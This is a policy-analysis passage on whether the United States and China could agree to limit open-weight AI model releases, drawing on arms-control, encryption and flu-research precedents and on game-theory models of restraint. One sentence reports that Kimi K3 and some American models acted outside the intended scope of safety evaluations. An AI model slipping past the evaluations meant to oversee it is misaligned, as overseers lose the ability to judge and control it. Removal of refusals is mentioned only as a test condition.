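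A company could try to avoid the rules by moving abroad. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. The October draft would give Beijing another way to block such a sale. It would also cover weights that a company moved from China to its own servers overseas, even if the company kept full control of them.

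The ministry's test still leaves a gap, because it covers only restricted technology that moves from China to another country. If a subsidiary in Singapore trained a model from scratch with its own staff on computers in Malaysia, the weights would never have been in China. Beijing could pressure the parent company, but it would have less power over a firm whose founders, staff and customers had all left China.

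Employees who leave are harder to control than companies. An engineer cannot legally take a company's weights to a new employer, but will take the knowledge of how to train a similar model. The proposed offence for leaks might deter an engineer whose family and property are in China.

Beijing cannot withdraw weights that are already public. Webster suggests in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, published in his newsletter Transpacifica, that companies might take old models off their main download pages to show compliance, with no practical effect.

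### Comparing the two governments

Beijing has more legal power than Washington to block open releases, because it can write a new rule without the legislature and without the risk that judges will strike it down on free-speech grounds. It also has a registration system and a draft licence that it could build on. Neither government seems willing to use such powers against open releases yet. According to the Trivium China Podcast, both also rejected a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier development.

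Either government could act quickly in an emergency. The June letter to Anthropic had an effect within hours, and Chinese officials could summon a company's founder the same day. The two governments would differ in what happened after the company objected.

Suppose both governments promise to stop developers from publishing any model that can take over a well-defended company network in half of its attempts once its refusals are removed. Suppose also that Meta and Moonshot have each finished a model above that level and want to publish it.

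| | Meta | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| What the government does | Sends a letter requiring an export licence | Refuses a licence, or tells the company privately not to publish |
| How the company objects | Sues, citing free speech and the exemption for public files | Lobbies ministries and the city government, or asks for an administrative review |
| Who has the last word | The courts | The Commerce Ministry, if it acts under the Export Control Law, which makes its review decision final |
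| What could free the model | A judge suspending the order, perhaps within weeks | A change of mind by the leadership, at any time |

If a judge sided with Meta, the company could release its weights the next day. Moonshot would then argue that holding back its model protected nobody, and Beijing would have little reason to disagree. The agreement would fail even though the White House had tried to keep it. A narrow statute passed beforehand would greatly reduce that risk.

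If Moonshot published a model's weights under its own name, Washington would assume that Beijing had allowed it. This assumption would make China's promise to prevent such releases more credible, because Beijing would have no good excuse for one and would have to expect the full penalty. An American president could blame the courts for a release by an American company, though it is unclear whether Xi would accept that.

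But outsiders would find it much harder to see how Beijing was keeping its word. If Moonshot published nothing, the reason might be a secret order, a commercial decision or an unfinished model. American measures, by contrast, tend to become public through lawsuits, leaks and congressional hearings. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium thinks that a serious incident could change Beijing's policy on open releases, but that officials would not share what had happened, as they did not with Covid. Washington might then get the restraint it wanted without learning about the danger that prompted it.

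The promise would also burden the two sides unequally. Most of the strongest American models are already closed, so the first company to object would probably be Chinese. Beijing could make its promise easier to believe by publicly excluding models above the danger level from automatic licences. Chinese companies would then know that they could not publish such a model, and Washington would notice if the ministry quietly changed the rule back.

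## What do earlier agreements on widely spread technologies show?

Governments have often tried to limit a technology that others already had. The closest precedents for open weights are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, encryption software, and research on dangerous viruses. The limits that lasted longest applied to physical things or to what people did with them, while limits on software and text at best delayed their spread.

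### Chemical weapons

Armies used chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as weapons in the First World War, but industry still needs all three for ordinary products, so no treaty could have banned them outright. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and now with 193 members, bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. According to the treaty text in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *CWC*, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A water company can therefore store the same chlorine that an army is forbidden to put into bombs. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out that prohibition is the default, so the treaty also covers chemicals not yet invented.

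Inspectors cannot see intentions, so the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Negotiators chose the chemicals for their toxicity, their history as weapons and their commercial use, according to *Fundamental Provisions* by India's National Authority CWC. Schedule 1 includes the nerve agent sarin, which has almost no peaceful use. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry may make in large quantities, according to the *Guide to Schedules* (2018) by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty. Chlorine is on none of the lists because it is too common to track.

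Members declare the plants that make or use the listed chemicals, and inspectors visit to check the declarations. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes these visits as cooperative, not as investigations. Members may trade chemicals on the first two schedules only with one another, which gives countries with a chemical industry a reason to join. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no government is known to have used this right.

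The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked well for declared stocks, though slowly. It gave the original members ten years to destroy their weapons, but the United States didn't finish until July 2023, sixteen years late. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything members had declared, roughly 72,000 tonnes.

Undeclared stocks have been harder to eliminate. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries removed and destroyed these, but the OPCW later found that government forces had used sarin and chlorine, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. Members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia's vetoes in the UN Security Council prevented stronger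 penalties.

Inspectors learned much more after the Syrian government fell in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and in August they confirmed the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) gives the background). According to Defence24, all 42 were empty, and 19 of the 26 questions about Syria's original declaration remain unanswered. Russia still disputes the findings against the old government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

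The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo showed that a private group could make and use chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, so the attack was not a failure of its inspections. The sect had bought its chemicals through front companies and built its own plant. That is harder to do unnoticed now that the treaty's member states have to control such purchases. They must also make private possession of chemical weapons a crime.

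A ban by purpose suits open weights in one respect, since a programming model, like chlorine, has far more legitimate uses than harmful ones. But the Chemical Weapons Convention gets much of its force from requiring that the types and quantities of chemicals held fit a permitted purpose. An inspector would have reason to question a farm that stores a hundred tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient. A company that needs a model for its accounts and a gang that needs one to break into computers each hold a single copy of the same file, so an inspector can't infer the owner's intent from the file.

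### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines what it bans by purpose, but it has no inspectors. By then several countries had run biological weapons programmes, and the organisms existed in nature and in many laboratories. The treaty has been in force since 1975. Members promise not to develop, make or keep biological weapons, and since 1987 they have been expected to report every year on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks. The treaty's permanent support unit had three staff when Wasil and colleagues reviewed the treaty in 2024.

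The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official guardians and broke it from the start. A secret organisation called Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people and produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox, some of it for intercontinental missiles. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected a leak from the plant, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect it. The West learned the scale of the programme only after two senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, then admitted the violation.

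Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent most of the 1990s trying to add inspections to it. The United States rejected the resulting proposal in 2001, partly to protect companies' secrets and partly because it doubted that inspections would work. Its ambassador, whom Wasil and colleagues quote, said that a country that cheated could still hide significant work "in legitimately undeclared facilities". His concern was reasonable, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and a germ sample is tiny and can be grown again. Without inspections, however, the treaty could not detect even a programme with 50,000 employees.

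Germs resemble weights in that one small sample is enough to make any number of copies, but they differ in how much skill the user needs. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, Aum Shinrikyo also tried to make biological weapons but failed, while its chemical attacks succeeded. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the main study of the sect, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues' *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012). He said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Lack of skill has therefore protected the public where the treaty could not. An open model that coached its users well could weaken that protection, so the reassuring record of biological terrorism is a poor guide to what happens after such a model is published.

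### Nuclear weapons

The basic physics of the atomic bomb did not stay secret for long. In August 1945 the US government published a general account of how it had built one. In the mid-1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and within three years they had a credible design. But they did not have the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, and making either takes large, unusual and expensive plants.

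The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, relies on controlling nuclear material. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for their uranium and plutonium. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. The agency's rough guide to how much must not go missing is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In return, members get help with civilian nuclear power, and the five recognised nuclear states promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

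President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since American security guarantees also persuaded allies such as West Germany and Japan to do without them. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Finke notes that many members still refuse to recognise that withdrawal.

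Iran's case shows that inspectors can confirm violations and verify compliance, but cannot save an agreement that a leading party no longer wants. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed the breach, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and close monitoring. Inspectors reported that Iran was complying, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, after which Iran gradually abandoned the limits.

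Writers on AI often compare advanced chips with enriched uranium, because both are scarce, physical and hard to make. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works by the political scientist Sophia Hatz (2025), reports two weaknesses in this comparison that supporters of chip controls admit. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A country denied chips can still download an open-weight model trained on someone else's, while a country denied uranium has no similar way to get a bomb.

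### Encryption software

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can open them. Companies could freely export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a couple of larger machines. The domestic version used 128-bit keys, which have 2^88 times as many possible values, too many for any computer to try.

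In the 1990s, anyone who wanted strong encryption could get it despite US export rules. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies were soon abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996. The export rules did not cover printed books, so supporters also printed the program's source code, shipped the pages to Europe and scanned them there. Foreign companies sold their own encryption products, too. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

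As a compromise, the US government began promoting the Clipper chip in 1993. The chip offered strong encryption but let the government keep a copy of the key, and hardly anyone bought it. The government also tried to get other countries to control encryption through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of exporting states founded in 1996. In December 1998 the members agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys above 64 bits, but the group's rules exempted software already in the public domain. In January 2000, partly under pressure from lawsuits over whether code is speech, the United States gave up most of its controls. Companies could then sell retail encryption of any strength to most countries after one technical review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government.

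The export controls on encryption had an effect for most of a decade. Millions of people abroad used browsers with weak encryption because Netscape and Microsoft couldn't ship them anything stronger, while criminals and dissidents who wanted PGP could download it. In 2015, fifteen years after the restriction ended, researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption, so even American users were at risk.

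Of the five cases, PGP looks most like open weights, because private developers published a useful file that anyone could copy. But PGP ran on any home computer, whereas the largest open models need a server with several advanced chips. PGP's encryption was also already good enough. The 128-bit cipher it adopted in 1992 still withstands every practical attack, so once one version was public, withholding later ones would have achieved little. An open model of 2026 will look weak beside those of 2028, so governments can still achieve something by holding back the later models.

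### The flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The bird flu virus H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which changes health officials should watch for. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

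The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity read both papers that autumn. In December it asked the journals to publish the conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not require this. The journals agreed to wait if the government could find a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers also began a 60-day pause on such experiments, which ended up lasting a year.

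Nobody found a workable way to share the details only with selected people. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February concluded that the papers should appear in full after a further delay. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his final version abroad. He applied under protest and received it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

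The US government used the delay, which lasted about half a year, to write its first general policy on reviewing the dangerous biological research it funds. The policy, released just before the board's second vote, told federal agencies to review their current and proposed projects so that they could spot such risks before a paper was written. Critics of the delay could fairly reply that many of Fouchier's colleagues already knew the main results, since he had presented them at a conference in September 2011.

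Published weights are ready to use, while these scientific papers were only instructions that took a specialised laboratory and years of training to follow. But AI developers have a compromise that the journals could not find between printing the details and withholding them. A developer can keep the weights and sell access to the model, so most users still get the benefit.

### Four properties compared

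The earlier agreements differ in whether anyone can recall the technology once it has spread, whether governments can still control a chokepoint (a scarce input or supplier), whether others can detect a breach, and whether the leading states gain from restraint.

| | Can anyone recall it? | Does a chokepoint remain? | Can others see a breach? | Do leading states gain from restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
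| Chemical weapons | Stocks, but not knowledge | Partly, in ingredients and plants | Use, usually; hidden stocks, rarely | Yes, since they have stronger weapons |
| Biological weapons | Stocks, but not natural germs or knowledge | Weakly, in laboratories and skill | Rarely | The US thought so; Soviet leaders did not |
| Nuclear weapons | Warheads and material, but not knowledge | Yes, in uranium and plutonium | Tests, nearly always; secret plants, sometimes | Yes, since they keep their own |
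| Encryption | No | Only in large software companies | Publication, yes; private copying, no | Less each year, as sales went abroad |
| Flu papers | Not after publication | Journals and funders before, laboratories after | Publication, yes | Mostly, at little cost |
| Open weights | No | Chips for training; servers for the largest models only | Open release, yes; secret transfer, no | It depends on how narrow the limit is |

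Open weights pose the same recall problem as encryption software and the flu papers. Governments have recovered physical objects, but never knowledge or files. South Africa dismantled its six atomic bombs before it joined the NPT in 1991, and inspectors could check the remaining uranium. Nobody tried to recall the encryption program PGP, and the US government never asked foreigners to delete their copies. A limit on weights can therefore work only by holding back those that are not yet public, as delaying the flu papers did.

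Nuclear technology has chokepoints that encryption software lacks, and open-weight models are somewhere between the two. Training a frontier model is closer to enriching uranium, because the computing power it requires is concentrated in a few countries. The United States has roughly three quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China has about 15 percent, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Running a small open model is closer to running the encryption program PGP, because people can do it on an ordinary computer with free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio.

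A given level of AI ability also moves from the first group towards the second over time. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Enriched uranium has never become cheap in this way. An agreement that relies on scarce hardware therefore has to keep dealing with new models, because it gradually loses control over older ones. Scher and colleagues similarly warn that hardware may spread and supply bottlenecks may loosen the longer governments wait.

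Inspections alone have often failed to reveal secret weapons programmes. Defectors exposed the Soviet germ programme, exiles exposed Iran's nuclear sites, and Syria's remaining weapons came to light after its government fell. Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991, although the IAEA had been inspecting its declared sites. In North Korea, however, the agency's samples showed in 1992 that the country had produced plutonium more often than it had declared. Accounting for material can thus expose a false declaration, but inspectors had to be at the right site, and there had to be material to measure.

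A public upload of model weights is as visible as a paper in *Nature*, but a private transfer can be hidden, as the Soviet Union's secret bioweapons program Biopreparat was. A private transfer also involves far fewer people who might defect and expose it.

The interests of the leading states explain more of the record than the quality of inspections does. President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, largely because his advisers thought that the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that poorer countries might copy them. The superpowers supported the NPT because it let them keep their own weapons. Hatz, following Boudreaux and colleagues, contrasts the NPT with the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have had an international body take over dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected that plan as an attempt to make America's lead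 permanent.

Such interests can also change. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 because it wanted to build some. In February 2023, Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty has since expired. Neither decision was mainly about whether the other side was hiding missiles.

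To Beijing, a general ban on open weights would look rather like the Baruch Plan, since the best closed models are American and the best open ones are mostly Chinese. A limit on models that would give a terrorist real help with a biological weapon is more like the NPT, because both governments would lose if such models spread and neither needs to publish one. But according to Boudreaux and colleagues, the superpowers could agree on the NPT only once each knew it was vulnerable to the other. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability between them would mean.

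### The case against these comparisons

Many scholars, including Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero, Rumtin Sepasspour, and Ian Stewart, think arms control is the wrong model for AI. Hatz collects their arguments. The most basic is that nuclear weapons have a narrow military use, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. Almost nobody needs a warhead, so a country that gives up warheads loses little else. Limits on AI would affect hospitals, schools and every software company, and governments would face pressure to weaken them from the first day.

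The critics add that arms control has dealt with things inspectors could count. Software is intangible, so a violation might leave nothing for a satellite to photograph. Governments also owned their nuclear weapons and could agree to give them up, while private companies develop most AI. After Hiroshima no government doubted what a nuclear weapon could do, but experts still dispute the dangers of AI. Finally, AI changes much faster than governments negotiate treaties. The NPT opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima, and the formal talks on the chemical weapons treaty took more than a decade.

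The objection that AI has many ordinary uses is strong against the comparison with nuclear agreements but weaker against the comparison with chemical ones. Chlorine also has many ordinary uses, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed for them for almost thirty years. This was possible because making sarin and treating water are separate activities. Attacking and repairing software take much the same skill, so the objection is stronger for hacking than for the narrow knowledge that helps someone make a biological weapon.

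Hatz defends the nuclear comparison, but not as a template. She found that researchers also use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what to avoid and to show that ambitious proposals were once respectable. She argues that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike. She is right about concepts but goes too far on warnings, because the Baruch Plan is a warning about AI only if the reason it failed, one side's fear of a permanent disadvantage, is present again. That fear is present with open weights, but the evidence for it has to come from facts about American and Chinese models rather than from nuclear history.

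Some defenders of the nuclear analogy make a weaker claim. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concedes that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly and uses the nuclear one partly because AI researchers already know its ideas. That familiarity makes the argument easier to follow, but it isn't evidence that what worked for nuclear weapons will work for AI. The paper is also about military AI systems, which governments own, so the critics' point about private companies matters less for them than for open-weight models.

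Concentrating inspections on chips could partly answer the critics' concerns about monitoring software. According to Hatz, Mauricio Baker, who studied how nuclear agreements were verified, argues that this focus could reduce the difficulties with AI to a level that inspectors have handled before. It would help with a limit on training, but not with weights that are already public.

The hardest objection to answer is that a list of forbidden capabilities would need frequent changes, which could easily be blocked. The Wassenaar Arrangement's members decide everything by consensus, and according to Wasil and colleagues, Russia has used its position to block updates since the invasion of Ukraine. Other members have had to coordinate new controls outside the arrangement. An agreement between two governments would have fewer vetoes, but either government could still block a change.

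Only the flu dispute moved at a pace close to that of AI. The American board received the papers in the autumn of 2011 and gave its final advice by the end of March 2012, in less time than open models now take to catch up with closed ones. The review was quick because it involved only two papers, two journals and a handful of officials, and because the researchers waited. Few developers can publish a model more capable than those already openly available, so a review before release could also be quick. But the flu researchers had little to lose by waiting a few months, and none had a competitor in another country about to publish the same result.

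## What shared rules on releasing weights have been proposed, and could they hold?

In June 2026 Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper proposed that the United States and China begin their cooperation on AI with open-weight models. Chinese and American experts have suggested several rules for which weights developers may publish. Some would stop a dangerous release, while others would only delay it. Most would burden China more than the United States.

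### The case for starting with open weights

Loke and Casper, writing in The Wire China, give verification as a main reason. A foreign government can check a closed model only if the developer cooperates, and otherwise has to take the developer's word. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so American and Chinese researchers can examine each other's models without asking the other government.

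They also think the two governments want similar things. Both promote open models as a source of growth, and an attack using one could turn the public in both countries against all of them. Open models also create value wherever people use them, so it is harder to treat progress in them as one country's gain and the other's loss. Officials on both sides already do related work. China's internet regulator urged open developers in 2025 to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a government-affiliated think tank tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. CAISI does similar work in the United States.

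Loke and Casper propose steps that would not need a treaty. They would start with a working group of technical and policy experts, advised by the leading developers, which would meet regularly to share concerns and good practice. If that went well, the group could write standards for high-risk open models and later discuss red lines for closed models too.

The argument about inspection is stronger for shared standards than for a limit on releases, because outsiders can inspect weights only after the developer has published them, and by then a failed test can't prevent the release. Published models would still be very useful for preparing a limit. American and Chinese testers could run the same test on Kimi K3 and gpt-oss, compare their scores and find where their methods differ, without either side revealing a secret. They could then use the agreed test on unreleased models.

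### What other experts want

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, published a joint proposal, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if others modify the model, so the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, such as by giving access only to vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer holds the model back. The danger threshold is lower for open models than for closed ones because the developer loses control of an open model after release.

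The framework is not binding, but experts from both countries have discussed it. Casper commented on it, and Concordia ran a workshop in Shanghai on governing open-weight models with FAR.AI, an American research group.

Tse and colleagues judge a model's danger by where people will use it, who might misuse it, what an attacker could gain from it and how well society can withstand the harm. Including society's defences is sensible, but it makes a shared threshold harder to set. A model that American and Chinese banks could withstand might do serious damage to hospitals in a poorer country, which would have no say in a bilateral agreement.

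Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July that testing would have to be global to work, so "even the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] would need to be on board". He thinks China may agree to testing for biological weapons risks, because it also has an interest in preventing such weapons. But he also wants to stop selling China powerful chips.

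In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a wider plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and a slower pace, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. If only democratic countries took part, Chinese open developers could keep their usual pace and narrow the gap.

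Testing models before release would be a smaller change for China than placing evaluators inside its companies. Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can already examine a public service before it launches.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that national AI safety institutes jointly develop the thresholds and test methods for a tiered system of releases, because people can download a model in countries that had no part in making it.

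Several American specialists on China would begin with steps short of shared rules. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace recommended technical exchanges without binding limits, on topics such as how to build test environments that models cannot escape, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). That would be useful to both sides, since the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, alongside American models that acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations. The former negotiator James Andrew Lewis said arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage, because he thought the two sides saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations.

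The data could come from unofficial meetings. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, recommended bringing more scientists into these meetings, including staff from American national laboratories. Their laboratory, Sandia, has a centre for cooperative monitoring.

### Five possible rules

A rule based on training size would cover every model trained with more than a set number of FLOP. It is easy to apply because nobody has to test the model. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as safety evaluations. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro falls just under that threshold. China's draft export controls and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both use 10^26 FLOP. None of the three bans publishing a model because of its training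 size alone.

Under a tested danger threshold, developers could not publish any model that proved too harmful after testers had fine-tuned it and given it tools. Tse and colleagues propose a red zone that works this way, and Amodei's mandatory tests could have the same result.

Testers could also assess a new model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people can already get. Tse and colleagues use this comparison, which includes closed models, to decide how closely to examine a model. An open model that exceeded the best closed ones would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only light checks.

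Under a fixed delay, a developer could release a model's weights only after a set time had passed since a closed model first reached the same capability. None of the release proposals above includes such a delay, though someone may have suggested one elsewhere. A twelve-month delay would roughly double the current lag of open models behind closed ones, but it would guarantee closed companies, most of them American, a year without open competition at each new level. If an open developer reached a capability first, the waiting period would never begin.

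Early access for defenders would give security companies and maintainers of important software a model before the public gets it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses this option mathematically. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, giving it first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group, and publishing the weights last.

### One model under all five rules

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a model with 10^25 FLOP. The model completes an average of 18 of the 32 steps on AISI's simulated company network. The best public model averages 17, as Kimi K3 did in July, and the best closed model averages 28.5. The first closed model to reach 18 did so five months ago. The limits in the table are invented for this example.

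| Rule | Limit | Result | What would block the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training size | 10^26 FLOP | The company may publish | A limit below 10^25 FLOP |
| Tested danger | 24 steps | The company may publish | A limit below 18 steps |
| Comparison with public models | At most 2 steps above the best public model | The company may publish | An allowance of less than 1 step |
| Fixed delay | 12 months after the first closed model | The company must wait 7 months | Only a delay without end |
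| Early access for defenders | 90 days | The company must wait 90 days | Nothing, since the rule only delays |

None of the rules permanently blocks the model at these limits. The danger threshold comes closest if testers examine the model properly. If fine-tuning and better tools raised the model's average from 18 to 25, the company could not publish it. The training-size rule can be too strict as well as too lenient. It would block a translation model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, even if that model was useless for hacking.

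The value of the 90 days for defenders depends on how quickly they work and how soon attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. In Commey's model, the chance that a defender finishes in time is

*P* = *μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)),

where *μ* is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, *λ* is the rate at which skilled attackers obtain a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the early access in years. His illustrative values are 2.5 for *μ* and 0.95 for *λ*. That means defenders take about five months on average, and attackers a little over a year. Ninety days then give a defender a 42 percent chance of finishing in time, and a full year gives 70 percent. If defenders need two years on average and attackers only three months, even a year gives them just 11 percent.

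### How small steps add up

The comparison with public models has a flaw that a single release doesn't reveal. Once the company publishes its model, the public record is 18 steps, and the next developer may go up to 20. If the record starts at *F* and each release may add *d* steps, the record after *n* releases can be as high as *F* + *nd*. With the numbers above, six releases at the full allowance give

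17 + 6 × 2 = 29 steps,

which is more than the best closed model in the example. If five developers each published twice a year and used the full allowance every time, the public would have such a model in a little over seven months. Every release would have obeyed the rule.

Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can compound even when each looks acceptable on its own. They ask developers to periodically review whether the threshold should change. But a developer that has added only two steps can always argue that the others caused most of the increase.

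A rule that compares open models with the closed frontier can also become more lenient over time. As closed models improve, an open model that once counted as close to the frontier will count as far below it, though it can do as much damage as before. The red lines in the Chinese framework limit this problem because they don't depend on how good closed models are.

The two governments could measure every release against the public record as it stood on the day they signed. With an allowance of two steps, nobody could publish a model above 19 steps, which is the same as setting a danger threshold of 19. They could instead let the record rise by a total of, say, four steps a year. Developers would then race to publish before a rival used up the allowance, unless the governments divided it between their companies like a fishing quota.

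### What each government gains by holding back

Suppose both countries can publish a model above the danger threshold. If either does, the resulting attacks do 6 units of harm to each country. The harm stays at 6 if both publish, because attackers will use the better model. Publishing also brings customers and influence, worth 2 units to the United States and 4 to China. Each cell lists the American result first.

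| | China holds back | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 0, 0 | −6, −2 |
| **United States publishes** | −4, −6 | −4, −2 |

China and the United States both do best if neither publishes its model weights. Publishing alone would lower China's payoff from 0 to −2 and the United States' from 0 to −4. But if either expects the other to publish, it does better to publish too, because the harm will happen anyway and publishing would at least win it customers. An agreement could therefore hold without punishments as long as each side trusted the other to keep it.

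The result changes if the governments expect the attacks to do only 3 units of harm to each country. China then gains 1 by publishing alone, so it publishes whatever the United States does. The United States then publishes too and ends at −1. To persuade China to hold back, the United States would have to offer it something worth more than 1.

Developers elsewhere make the agreement more fragile. Let *q* be the chance that a French or Korean company, for example, publishes an equally dangerous model anyway. Holding back then prevents the harm only if nobody else publishes, so a government benefits from it only if

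(1 − *q*) × harm > gain from publishing.

With a harm of 6, China should hold back only if *q* is below one third, and the United States only if it is below two thirds. These thresholds differ only because China is assumed to gain more from publishing. There are good reasons to think it does, but nobody has measured these payoffs.

### Why China would lose more

An American company barred from publishing a model's weights could still sell access to the model from its own data centres. A Chinese company would find that harder because it is short of chips and foreign customers distrust Chinese services. Publishing the weights gets around both problems, so a limit on releases would take away China's main way of competing abroad and leave the American lead in closed models intact.

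Chinese developers also don't need to match American companies at every point to influence the world market, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said in October, according to China Daily. As Chinese models improve, more of them will exceed a fixed danger threshold. The China Daily report cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmarks in October, compared with 9 percent in May.

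Hedlin proposes reducing the imbalance by having the United States build its own frontier open-weight models. The two governments would then make comparable promises, and an American proposal would look less like a pretext for holding back China's industry. He suggests that Washington promise to pay tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety.

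This would make an agreement fairer but not necessarily more stable. If the American gain from publishing rose from 2 to 4, the United States would also want to leave the agreement once the risk of a release elsewhere passed one third. American companies that had built businesses on open weights would lobby against the limit, as Chinese ones presumably would.

### What Washington could offer

More advanced chips would probably interest Beijing most, although Chinese companies have been ordering few of the chips they are already allowed to buy. Washington has reviewed export licences for certain advanced chips case by case since January 2026, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). It could therefore approve more without changing the rule. But the same chips would help Chinese companies train stronger models, which is why Amodei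 opposes selling them.

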